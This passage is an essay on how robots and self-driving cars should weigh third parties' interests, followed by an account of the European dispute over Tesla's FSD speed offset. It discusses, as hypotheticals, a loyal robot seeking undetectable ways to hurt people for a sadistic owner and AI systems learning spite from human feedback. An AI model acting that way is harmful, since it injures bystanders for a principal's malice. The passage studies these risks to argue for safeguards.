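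Many complaints mix an interest with a wish. If a user sends the robot to the shops in an obscene costume, passers-by may object because they want a pleasant street, because they disapprove of the user, or both. Dworkin discusses similar complaints about the public display of pornography. He thinks ignoring every mixed complaint would be unfair to people who care about their surroundings, so he allows restrictions that do no serious damage to the people they restrict. A rule could reasonably require the user to put a coat on the robot outdoors, but not to change what it wears at home.

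### Preferences for someone else's suffering

A robot can refuse many cruel requests by weighing the victim's loss against the user's gain. If a user asks the robot to charge at a flatmate with a kettle as a prank, and the flatmate would lose 3 points while the user would gain 1, the total is −2 and the robot refuses. But if the user streams the prank to four friends who each gain a point, the total becomes +2 and the robot goes ahead.

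The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, would leave out the enjoyment of both the user and the audience. Harsanyi thought that what is good for people ultimately depends on their own preferences, or on those they would have if they knew the facts and thought carefully. Yet he excluded "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" even when they survive careful thought, because our moral commitments to others rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another. He excluded only the hostile preferences, so a sadist keeps every ordinary claim, such as a claim to hot coffee.

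Harsanyi acknowledged that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart disagreed. Smart imagined a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that others are in torment and delights in it. He thought this universe was better than one in which the same being is sad. His example is a fair argument against condemning the enjoyment itself, but nobody in it is harmed. A robot could stage a mock sword fight for a user who enjoys violence and still refuse to frighten anyone who hadn't agreed to it.

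In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell applies Harsanyi's view to machines. He imagines Robbie, a robot completely loyal to its owner, Harriet. If Harriet is indifferent to other people, Robbie jumps the queue at the supermarket and walks past someone having a heart attack so that her ice cream won't melt. If she is sadistic, Robbie looks for legal or undetectable ways to hurt people. Russell concludes that the robot must also consider other people's preferences.

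Those preferences can be hostile too. Russell describes a person's satisfaction as their own well-being plus a caring factor times someone else's. If A and B are the well-being of Alice and Bob, then

Alice's satisfaction = A + c × B

Bob's satisfaction = B + k × A

A robot that maximizes the total is therefore maximizing

(1 + k) × A + (1 + c) × B

Bob's well-being has a weight of 1 + c, where c is Alice's caring factor, a measure of how she feels about him. If she hates him so much that c is below −1, the robot scores highest by making him miserable. When several people have feelings about Bob, their caring factors add up.

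| Feelings about Bob | Weight if the robot counts everything | Weight if it ignores hostile feelings | Weight if it ignores all feelings about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has any | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One person dislikes him (−0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Four people dislike him (−0.3 each) | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three people love him (+0.4 each) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1 |

Harsanyi and Russell want to ignore hostile feelings. This protects unpopular people, but it still gives popular people more weight. Dworkin's proposal gives everyone the same weight. That is better for a shared robot, because a shy flatmate shouldn't get less help than a charming one.

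Russell is more hesitant about envy than about sadism. He retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who lost his house and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was quite happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. Most envy is milder, as when a user wants the best garden in the street. Russell suspects that it may be part of people's self-esteem.

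Envy is also hard to detect. If Alice has a caring factor of 0.5 but also loses 0.3 points for every point by which Bob is better off than she is, her satisfaction is

A + 0.5 × B − 0.3 × (B − A) = 1.3 × A + 0.2 × B

She makes the same choices as someone with no envy and a caring factor of 0.2/1.3, or about 0.15. A robot that learns only from choices can't distinguish between these two people, so it can't determine how much concern for Bob would remain if it removed the envy. In the garden example, the robot could avoid this problem by improving the user's lawn and never damaging anyone else's.

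In *Laundering preferences*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (1995) argues for filtering people's preferences before adding them together. Rights usually apply after this calculation, by ruling out certain results. He points out that a nasty preference can still affect the choice among the results that rights allow. For example, a robot with a hard limit on touching people would never hit the user's flatmate, but if it still counted the user's malice, it might vacuum outside the flatmate's door during every phone call. Goodin would keep rights as a second safeguard.

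Robots that learn from feedback could apply the input filter before they learn. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* warns that AI systems might infer spite from human preferences, and suggests filtering out feedback that could select for it. If a user praised a home robot for frightening a flatmate, the robot's software could discard that praise.

Goodin tries to justify laundering preferences by appealing to people's own preferences. Some people wish they didn't want what they want, and many would give up meddling with others if others stopped meddling with them. His argument about sadists is less convincing. He says sadists enjoy humiliating people only because society recognizes their victims as people, so they implicitly want public policy to respect human dignity. But a sadist could want society to respect people in general and still want to humiliate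 a particular flatmate.

Excluding some preferences therefore seems to require a moral standard from outside the preferences themselves. Harsanyi's list of preferences to exclude includes resentment, but a tenant may justly resent a landlord who won't fix the heating. A woman may want her robot to keep out a violent former partner, which will make him unhappy. Distinguishing these cases from malice requires judging who has wronged whom. Harsanyi conceded that an earlier philosopher had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a clear criterion, and he left the problem for another occasion. Russell himself says that AI researchers shouldn't decide what people ought to want, which is hard to reconcile with excluding some of what they do want.

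This objection is correct, but it applies to any robot that considers third parties, since considering them is already a moral decision. Harsanyi accepted that reason alone can't persuade someone who has no interest in the common good. Makers can avoid many difficult judgements by regulating actions instead of motives. For example, the robot may lock the door against the former partner but may not chase him down the street, whatever its user feels about him.

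### Adding up interests or protecting them

After excluding interests based on meddling or malice, a robot's designers can account for the rest either by adding other people's welfare to the robot's objective as a weighted term or by protecting people with hard constraints.

Harsanyi's theory favours adding. He assumed that individuals and a moral observer all choose consistently under risk, and that the observer prefers anything that somebody prefers and nobody opposes. He proved that the observer must then maximize a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction:

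W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

Each U is one person's satisfaction and each a is a positive weight. Treating everyone alike makes the weights equal.

Giving everyone's interests equal weight would make a robot nearly useless to the person who bought it. In another of Russell's stories, Harriet comes home hungry and Robbie tells her to make her own dinner, because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell accepts that it needs some loyalty to its owner, perhaps related to the price she paid. But giving the owner more weight also permits more harm to others. If the owner's points count five times as much as a neighbour's, the robot will take 4 points of sleep from the neighbour to save the owner 1 point of trouble.

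A better approach is to treat helping and harming differently. A robot may help its user far more than it helps strangers, as a paid carer does, but paying for the robot doesn't give the user a right to have it injure anyone. For example, the robot doesn't have to make coffee for the neighbour, but it must not scald him. It should also stop to call an ambulance for the person having the heart attack, because the user's only loss would be some ice cream.

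Even with equal weights, maximizing a sum can impose a large loss on one person for the sake of small gains to many others. If a delivery robot's route past a bedroom window gives 100 customers a tenth of a point each and takes 8 points from the sleeper, the total is +2 and the robot takes that route every night. Dworkin describes rights as trumps over totals like this. Harsanyi also defended stable rights, as part of a rule that maximizes welfare in the long run. People need to know what they can rely on to plan their lives, and the sleeper can't rely on a quiet night if the robot's route depends on each night's total.

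No useful robot can avoid every effect on other people, however, so absolute protections make sense only for serious interests, such as avoiding injury, getting a night's sleep or being able to leave the building. Minor interests, such as avoiding a few seconds' wait at the lift, can simply be weighed against the user's preferences.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

A weight is useful only if the robot can compare one person's gain with another's loss. Russell quotes the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1871 that nobody can make this comparison. According to Jevons, if one mind were a thousand times more sensitive than another in every respect, we could never discover it. For example, Alice might value a pinprick at −1 and a lollipop at +1, or at −1,000 and +1,000. She would give up one lollipop to avoid one pinprick in either case, so her choice wouldn't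 show how strongly she feels.

Harsanyi replied that people constantly make such comparisons, for example when a family on a trip has one nut left and must decide who needs it most. They imagine being in the other person's position, with that person's tastes and background. This assumes that people react alike once we allow for the differences we can observe. No experiment can test this assumption, but Harsanyi points out that we also depend on it when we believe that other people have feelings at all.

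In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, Adler builds on Harsanyi's method but argues that it ignores the limits of personal identity. An adult can probably imagine being another adult whom a robot keeps awake. It is much less clear what it would mean for that adult to imagine being a toddler, with a toddler's understanding of the world.

Russell thinks that people's preference scales differ, but usually not by huge factors, and suggests comparing preferences in a common unit such as time. A nurse on night shifts might accept 20 minutes of extra housework to keep the robot vacuuming at 2 a.m., while a neighbour would give up an hour to avoid being woken. On this measure, the robot should wait until morning. But time isn't a neutral measure, because an hour matters more to someone with two jobs than to someone who has retired.

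Comparing the strength of people's preferences can also favor those who appear to feel everything more intensely. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gets so much pleasure from everything that maximizing total pleasure would mean giving them everything. A robot that judges intensity by loudness could similarly give too much weight to a user who shouts whenever the coffee is late. Fixed protections limit the damage from such mistakes because they don't depend on how loudly a user complains.

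### Robots that consider other people

AI researchers call unintended damage outside the assigned task a side effect. Most methods for avoiding side effects try to reduce the robot's overall impact on its surroundings, according to *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019). Others are based on how the robot's actions will affect its own future abilities. *Be Considerate* (2021) argues that the effects that matter are those on other people's welfare and on what they can still do.

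The trolley on the wheelchair ramp illustrates the difference. If the robot can climb the steps beside the ramp, leaving the trolley there doesn't reduce its own abilities at all, yet the flatmate can't leave the flat. In *Be Considerate*, the learning program takes account of the future welfare and agency of others, and an adjustable setting determines how much they matter compared with the robot's own task. A simplified version is

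score = (1 − k) × task reward + k × change in others' welfare

If leaving the trolley on the ramp saves 1 point of task time and leaves the flatmate 6 points worse off, a robot that gives the flatmate's interests weight k and task time weight 1 − k moves the trolley whenever 6k is greater than 1 − k, which means k above 1/7, or about 0.14. If the maker let the user choose k, the user could set it below that threshold, and the robot would leave the trolley where it stops the flatmate from getting out.

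*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* projects the robot's own rewards onto other people, so the robot doesn't have to know what they want. A robot that loses points for collisions will treat a collision as bad for a child too. This resembles Harsanyi's assumption that people are alike, but it is far less reliable between a machine and a person, since a robot isn't burned by hot coffee and doesn't need sleep. The paper suggests combining the method with learning other people's actual rewards, which would help with adults who give the robot enough evidence of what they want.

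Another problem is that people who share a robot may mislead it to get more of its help. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximize the sum of several people's rewards but starts out unsure what each of them wants. For example, the robot might do one job each evening for Ann and Ben.

| Job | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben | Total |
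|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Laundry | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cleaning | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If Ann and Ben answer honestly, the robot does the laundry. But if Ann claims that cooking is worth 5 to her, the robot cooks instead, and she gains one point while Ben loses two. Ben can exaggerate too, and then the robot learns only which of them exaggerates more.

Fickinger and colleagues discourage lying by having people act first, so that the robot learns from what they do. To convince the robot that she doesn't care about laundry, Ann would have to neglect laundry she needs. If she loses 2 points an evening for ten evenings and later gains 1 point for each evening the robot works, she comes out ahead only after 20 evenings of robot work. In a follow-up paper on "collegial" mechanisms, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that people's work reveals their preferences if they get a large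 enough share of the rewards through their own actions.

A home robot that works every evening for years is unlikely to meet that condition, since Ann might need only a few weeks to make up what she lost through her deception. The method also depends on everyone doing some of the work, so the robot would learn nothing about neighbours and toddlers, who do none.

People may also disagree about facts. Russell describes finding, with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai, that when people have different beliefs, a plan that serves them all efficiently must give more weight over time to those whose predictions come true. If Alice is sure it will rain and Bob is sure it won't, both are happy with a plan to see Alice's film if it rains and go to Bob's beach if it doesn't. That is acceptable for an outing, but a parent who wrongly predicts that a child will stay out of the corridor shouldn't thereby reduce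 the child's protection.

### Cars with adjustable ethics

In 2017, the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would let users of self-driving cars decide how much other people's lives count. A passenger could turn it towards altruism, which favours people outside the car, or egoism, which favours those inside, with an impartial setting in the middle.

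In a simplified version, each passenger's life has weight s and each outsider's has weight 1 − s. If a crash must kill either one passenger or n pedestrians, the car saves the passenger when s is greater than n × (1 − s). When s is 0.5, the impartial setting, the car saves the larger group. When s is 0.9, it saves one passenger even if eight pedestrians die as a result.

Contissa and his co-authors had a legal reason for giving passengers this choice. In many countries, the law may excuse someone who harms another person to save their own life in an emergency. A programmer who decides in advance that one stranger should die instead of another can't easily use that excuse. The knob would return the decision to a person whose life is at stake. But the passenger would probably set it calmly before the trip, so the excuse doesn't apply well to them either. The philosopher Patrick Lin made a similar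 criticism in 2014, arguing that an owner who chose such a setting would be deciding in advance whom the car should hit.

Jason Millar, who works on the ethics of engineering, defended user choice by comparing it to a patient's right to decide about medical treatment. The comparison works for a lone passenger who would rather the car hit a wall than a pedestrian, but not for one who would rather it hit the pedestrian, because a patient who accepts a treatment doesn't kill a bystander.

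Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that the law should require one setting for everyone. They think free choice leads to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose each person has a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000 of being the lone passenger in a crash where the car must sacrifice either that passenger or two people outside. Each person is then twice as likely to be one of the two outside. The table shows a person's risk of death per 100,000.

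| Your car | Everyone else's car is selfish | Everyone else's car is impartial |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2 | 0 |
| Impartial | 3 | 1 |

A selfish setting lowers your own risk by 1, whatever others do. But if everyone chooses it, everyone has a risk of 2. A mandatory impartial setting reduces everyone's risk to 1 and protects considerate people from having to take on extra risk while others refuse to.

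The argument is strong for people who are as likely to be outside a car as inside one. Someone who nearly always travels by car might have only a quarter of the average risk as an outsider. Their risk is 0.5 if all cars are selfish and 1 if all are impartial, so they have no self-interested reason to accept the rule. A pedestrian who never rides in a car gains from the rule but has no car to set, so they can't offer drivers anything in return. The case for protecting pedestrians must therefore rest on fairness as well as mutual advantage.

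Crashes that force a choice between lives are rare, but the weight a car gives to its passengers' safety would also affect ordinary driving, such as how close it passes to a cyclist to stay clear of oncoming traffic. An egoistic setting, which favors the passengers, could therefore add a little to other people's risk on every trip.

### What people say they would buy

A mandatory setting could backfire if it put people off buying safer cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) examined this in six online surveys of 1,928 US participants.

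In the first survey in *The social dilemma*, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, of 451 people, average approval of sacrificing the passenger was 23% when it would save one pedestrian, and rose with the number of lives saved. In the third, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy different cars, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 50 for a car that protected its passengers, but 19 for a car that minimized deaths when they imagined themselves and a relative as the people it would sacrifice. In another survey, of 393 people, the likelihood of buying a self-driving car averaged 59 without a law requiring it to minimize deaths and 21 with one.

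Participants approved of a rule for cars in general that they didn't want in their own. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports that moral approval also fell when participants imagined a colleague or relative in the car with them. A robot that asks users what they want from their own machine will probably get a more selfish answer about other people's safety than one that asks what all such machines should do.

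Bonnefon and colleagues worried that regulation might delay the adoption of safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented. If 100,000 self-driving cars prevented 10 deaths a year through better driving, and an impartial setting prevented another 0.1, a law requiring that setting would lose its benefit if it put off about 1% of buyers. This is a serious objection to Gogoll and Müller, but it depends on people refusing to buy cars because of how they would behave in extremely rare crashes, and the surveys measured only what people said about imaginary purchases.

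Later studies support the moral judgement more clearly than the reluctance to buy. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), people driving a virtual car had to choose which of two groups to hit. They generally spared the larger group, and the researchers argued for a mandatory ethics setting. The Moral Machine website collected about 40 million judgements from around the world, and its creators reported in 2018 that these also showed a strong preference for saving more lives. Neither project tested whether people would buy a car that might sacrifice them.

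The reluctance to buy may also depend on how researchers ask. In 2021, the psychologists Rose Martin, Petko Kusev and Paul van Schaik reported that participants' moral judgements and willingness to buy changed with how easily they could take the perspectives of the people involved. People who imagine themselves only as passengers may forget that they will also be pedestrians.

### People who can't speak for themselves

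Some of the people a robot affects, such as toddlers and passers-by, will never give it feedback.

Harsanyi's theory suggests asking users which rule they would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone it affects. Suppose two of the 20 people on a street own fast delivery robots. Each owner gains 4 points from the speed, and each of the other 18 people loses half a point from having to step aside. An owner who considered only their own position would choose the fast setting. But the average change over all 20 positions is (8 − 9)/20, or −0.05 points, so someone with an equal chance of being in any of them would reject it.

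The equal-chance question works less well for serious harm, because enough small gains for other people can make a terrible result for one person look acceptable on average. The philosopher John Rawls, who used a similar thought experiment, judged basic social arrangements largely by how they treat the worst-off people. Harsanyi thought Rawls's approach was irrational because it can mean giving up large gains for most people to avoid a tiny risk to one. A robot could use the equal-chance question for minor inconveniences and follow fixed protections against injury.

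Another option is to let someone speak on the person's behalf. A parent usually knows where a child plays and what frightens them, and a relative may know what a person with dementia used to value. But in the corridor example, the parent may also be the user waiting for coffee. The tighten-only rule would stop that parent from loosening the child's protection. When nobody in the household is impartial, the child's basic protection has to come from outside the household.

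No one can appoint a representative for every passer-by, so a robot's protections should apply to anyone its sensors detect. If a robot slowed down only for people whose faces were on a household list, it would give the most protection to those who could already complain to its user. Robots should also assume that an unidentified shape could be a person, because a child under a blanket doesn't look like one.

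Animals can't complain either. *Be Considerate* extends consideration even to things that only react to a robot's actions, such as waterways. Russell observes that public policy gives little weight to the preferences of rats, and a robot will often have to do the same. But a robotic mower that works at night can injure hedgehogs, which tend to curl up instead of running away. A user who prefers night mowing loses very little if the mower waits until morning.

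## What happened when drivers could choose how far to exceed the speed limit?

A driver who exceeds the speed limit gains a little time, while people outside the car bear much of the risk. Tesla has let customers do this on public roads with a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. The company called it Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and in late 2026 renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Drivers choose the speed settings themselves, so the car doesn't have to infer what they want. The dispute is about how far above the limit the car should let them go.

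### Mad Max in the United States

In October 2025, some Tesla drivers reported on social media that an aggressive driving profile called Mad Max could take their cars above the posted limit. Tesla reposted a description that praised the profile for weaving through traffic "at an incredible pace" and recommended it to people running late. Shepardson reports in *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, asked Tesla for information. The agency also said that the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" and for obeying traffic law.

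Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Six reports described cars that ran a red light and then crashed. The reports concern FSD as a whole, so they can't show how much danger Mad Max added.

The American profiles run from Sloth and Chill through Standard to Hurry and Mad Max. The driver chooses a driving style instead of a number, and may not know how fast the car will go on a particular street.

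### A percentage over the limit in Europe

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on 10 April 2026, which made the Netherlands the first European country to allow it outside test drives, as heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reported. The European version has no profiles. It has two other speed functions, which Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) describes. Contextual Max Speed adjusts the car's speed to the surrounding traffic. Speed Offset lets the driver choose a margin above the limit:

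highest speed = detected limit × (1 + offset)

At first, drivers could set the offset as high as 50%, which let the car go 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone or 75 km/h on a 50 km/h road.

A percentage offset applies to every speed limit the car detects until the driver changes it, so an offset chosen on an empty motorway also raises the car's speed outside a school. With ordinary cruise control, a driver who sets the speed to 130 km/h on a motorway has to choose a new speed after leaving it.

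On 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the EU committee that would vote on whether to approve FSD across the bloc. It objected to "allowing automated systems to systematically exceed legal speed limits" and recommended voting against approval unless Tesla removed the function. Officials in Estonia and Denmark, which had allowed the system, replied that the driver remained responsible. Tesla agreed, according to InsideEVs, arguing that the human is ultimately in control and can take over at any time.

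That answer identifies who should obey the law, but it doesn't make pedestrians any safer. It is also less convincing for an offset than for a pedal, because a driver using the pedal has to keep pressing it to speed, while a driver who sets an offset decides once and the car then speeds automatically. Whether the law should hold that driver alone liable is a separate question.

### How much the approval tests show

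NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reported that Tesla had given its own published safety statistics to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, and that independent researchers considered the figures misleading marketing. RDW replied in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it had checked Tesla's data and analysis and carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. It now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents.

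Tesla's *Article 39*, the safety case it published for European approval, reports 2,229 major collisions in about 12.6 billion km among European drivers who had active safety features such as emergency braking but not FSD. At that rate, drivers would have about four major collisions in 24 million km, so a record without any would be mildly encouraging. It would be almost no evidence about deaths, because even at a typical Dutch rate of roughly five deaths per billion kilometres, the expected number over that distance is only about 0.1.

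Tesla also reports that cars using FSD in North America had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features, depending on the type of road. The company acknowledges that it didn't control for traffic, weather or time of day, so the difference may arise because drivers use FSD when driving is easier.

Even if the whole difference were real, it wouldn't justify the offset, because Tesla could supply the same steering and braking without letting the car speed. The useful comparison is between FSD with an offset and FSD without one. The offset would save lives only if many drivers refused to use the system at the legal limit and drove less safely by themselves. That is possible, just as a law requiring impartial crash settings might put people off safer cars, but none of Tesla's studies tests it.

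### The Belgian road test

In July 2026, Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla with FSD about 400 km over three days. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), the car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h road segments the group tested around Brussels, where it averaged 44 km/h. It also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where that is illegal. But the group found it cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and it often gave way to them early.

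A car at 44 km/h has (44/30)², or about 2.15 times, the kinetic energy of the same car at 30 km/h, and it needs more distance to stop. Suppose a child steps out 13.3 m ahead, the brakes take one second to come on, and the car then slows at 7 m/s². A car at 30 km/h stops just in time. A car at 44 km/h travels 12.2 m before it starts to brake and hits the child at about 42 km/h. A computer might react in half a second, which would let the slower car stop within 9.1 m. The faster car would still hit a child who stepped out 9.1 m ahead at about 37 km/h.

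In 2009, Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander used German crash records to estimate how an adult pedestrian's risk of death depends on impact speed. Their formula gives a risk of about 1.5% at 30 km/h and 5% at 44 km/h. Driving at 44 km/h instead of 30 km/h saves the driver 38 seconds per kilometre.

The car may have averaged 44 km/h because the driver chose an offset of almost 50%, because it followed faster traffic, or because it misread the limit. There is good reason to suspect misreading, since the screen often displayed a limit of 50 even though it showed that the system had recognised the 30 km/h signs. Johanna.be compared this to "a passenger constantly reassuring the driver" that the limit was 50.

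The distinction matters because the offset multiplies the limit the car detects, including any error in it. The table shows the highest speed each offset allows.

| Road | No offset | 10% offset | 50% offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h zone, detected correctly | 30 km/h | 33 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 30 km/h zone, misread as 50 | 50 km/h | 55 km/h | 75 km/h |

A driver who chose no offset could therefore go faster in a misread zone than one who chose the maximum in a zone the car read correctly. Restricting drivers' choices does not stop the car from misreading the limit. Makers could reduce these errors by having the car use the lower value whenever a sign and the stored limit disagree. The car would then sometimes obey a sign meant for a side road. Because sudden braking on a fast road is dangerous, it would need to slow down gradually and let the driver correct it.

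Misreading also weakens the argument that the driver is responsible. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD in Belgium, described it as a learning system and said the driver "remains 100% responsible" for stepping in when it makes a mistake. But a driver who trusts the number on the screen may not realise the system has made one.

The test was small, and the group that ran it campaigns on the issue. RDW said it would consider the report but needed all the relevant context before drawing conclusions. Tesla's own tests in six other European cities had much better results, with 649 passes out of 652 in school zones. But the car passed those tests unless Tesla's safety driver intervened, so the results depended partly on how much speeding that driver would tolerate.

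### Does the offset break the rules?

In September 2026, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit organisation in Brussels, called on governments to reject both of Tesla's speed functions. ETSC states its legal conclusion in the title of *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026).

The main rules are in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist a driver with steering and speed. EU law lets manufacturers request exemptions for new technology, and Tesla requested five. One was for permission to exceed the detected limit "in certain cases" to suit the surrounding traffic. That request covers Contextual Max Speed, which the Finnish transport agency Traficom also describes as a departure from current legislation. But ETSC pointed out in the Czech news report *Spor o Tesla FSD v Evropě sílí*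 (Týden.cz, 2026) that Tesla did not request an exemption for the offset.

If the offset needs an exemption, the failure to request one is a serious flaw. Defenders can reply that no exemption is needed because the driver, not the system, chooses to exceed the limit. Driver-set offsets aren't unique to Tesla. A test protocol for trucks from Euro NCAP (2025), which rates vehicle safety, includes an offset in its definition of the speed a driver may set.

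Governments had already debated whether assisted driving should enforce speed limits. In a UN working party, ETSC argued that drivers had no justification for setting a speed above the limit, but accepted that drivers should be able to override the system with the accelerator. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom supported a different option, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. One argument for it was that managing speed works better when it applies to all vehicles, not just selected ones. The working party chose that option, and France and Germany later pressed Tesla to restrict the offset.

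### From 50% to 10%

On 3 November 2026, the Dutch authority RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). RDW confirmed in its notice that it had assessed and approved the changes, and that the new name will appear on the car's display and in the manual. According to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), the maximum offset above the speed limit fell from 50% to 10%, the offset now returns to zero each time the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default.

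Germany had said it would vote for the system if Tesla renamed it and limited the offset to 10%. France had opposed the system, then run its own tests. On 4 December, its transport minister announced that France would vote in favour, as Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported. France also asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads.

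The EU vote had not taken place by 5 December. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the committee's meeting had moved to 15 December, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) described a vote that day as possible. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Italy also supports approval, and together with Germany and France it has about 47% of the population. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026), the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before EU approval.

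A rejection would end the national approvals given by the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries. According to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, approval would require the Commission to propose changes to the UN regulation, so it would affect more than Tesla. ETSC objects that the committee meets in private, which leaves road safety groups no formal way to take part.

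### Should a car keep up with traffic?

Tesla's best argument for going over the limit is that a car travelling much more slowly than everyone else can be dangerous, because other drivers come up behind it quickly, follow too closely or overtake. A car that kept to the limit would often be in this situation, because many people speed. Depending on the European country, 35% to 75% of drivers exceed the limit on urban roads and 23% to 59% on motorways, according to seminar conclusions from the Global Road Safety Facility (2023).

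A 1964 American study by David Solomon supports the argument. He compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers in crashes on rural highways with the speeds of other traffic. Crash rates were lowest for drivers close to the average speed and higher for much slower and much faster drivers. But some of the slow cars were slowing to turn, and when the Research Triangle Institute separated out turning vehicles in 1970, the extra risk for slow drivers shrank considerably. In 2001, Craig Kloeden and colleagues found no evidence in rural South Australia that driving below the average speed increased the risk of a crash causing injury. Their earlier study in Adelaide found that this risk roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above a 60 km/h limit.

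Tesla offers evidence that its contextual function follows the speed of traffic rather than exceeding it. The company took 708 random samples from test drives in Europe in which the function had raised the car's maximum speed and the car was going faster than the detected limit. In the 680 samples left after removing those below 25 km/h, the Tesla was faster than the median of the surrounding traffic in only 12, and it was never faster than the fastest car nearby.

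This is reasonable evidence that the function does what Tesla designed it to do. But every sample had another vehicle ahead or behind, and a car can't go faster than the one in front of it for long, so the samples can't show what happens on an empty street. They also don't cover speeds the driver chose with the offset. Most importantly, keeping pace with traffic is safe only if the traffic is going at a safe speed.

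Tesla adds that the function corrects for limits the system has detected wrongly. That would help if the car wrongly detected a limit of 50 on a motorway. In the Belgian zones, the car detected limits that were too high, and a function that can only raise the maximum speed wouldn't correct that.

The case for matching the speed of traffic is much stronger on a motorway than on a residential street. Almost everyone on a motorway is in a vehicle moving in the same direction, so matching speeds reduces the speed differences between them. A pedestrian moves at about 5 km/h however fast the cars are going, so a car that speeds up to match other cars increases the difference between its speed and that of a pedestrian crossing the road.

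When a car matches traffic, other people also lose a benefit. On a street with one lane in each direction, a car that keeps to 30 km/h holds the cars behind it to 30 as well. If it matches the drivers around it instead, those who want to go fastest set the speed of the street. This makes little difference when only a few cars do it, but if many did, speeds that now count as speeding would become normal.

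Small changes in average speed can have large effects. ETSC estimates that about 2,000 lives a year could be saved if average speeds on all EU roads dropped by 1 km/h. Göran Nilsson's power model, a standard rule in road safety, relates crashes to average speed:

new number of fatal crashes = old number × (new speed / old speed)^k

Nilsson used k = 4. In 2009, Rune Elvik re-analysed the evidence and estimated k at about 2.6 for urban roads, with wide uncertainty. If all traffic on an urban road went 10% faster, the predicted increase in fatal crashes would be about 28% with Elvik's value and 46% with Nilsson's. A single car with a 10% offset adds very little to that total, but the EU is deciding what to allow in every car of this kind.

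### Advice, resistance or a fixed ceiling

Intelligent speed assistance takes the opposite approach to an offset. It detects the limit and helps or forces the driver to keep to it. An advisory system only displays the limit or warns the driver. An overridable system limits the car's speed, but the driver can override it by pressing harder on the accelerator or switch it off. A non-overridable system prevents the driver from exceeding the limit.

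Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate predicted in 2005 what would happen if every vehicle in Britain had each kind.

| Kind of system | Predicted cut in injury crashes | Predicted cut in fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 10% | 18% |
| Driver can switch the limiter on or off | 10% | 19% |
| Non-overridable | 20% | 37% |

All of these figures are estimates, based on the researchers' predictions of how speeds would change and the known relationship between speed and crashes. Measuring the effect on crashes directly would require a very large trial. In a later British trial, 79 people each drove for four months with an overridable system, or about 26 years of driving in total. Few drivers have an injury crash in 26 years, so the trial could measure speeds but not crashes.

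That trial did show why an overridable system might achieve so much less. The system reduced speeding, but Frank Lai and Carsten reported in 2012 that drivers tended to override it on the roads where they perhaps needed it most. In the Swedish city of Lund, András Várhelyi and colleagues tested an accelerator pedal in 284 vehicles that pushed back when the driver reached the speed limit. Average speeds fell and drivers' speeds varied less. Holding many cars to the limit can also bring their speeds closer together, which matters for the argument about keeping pace.

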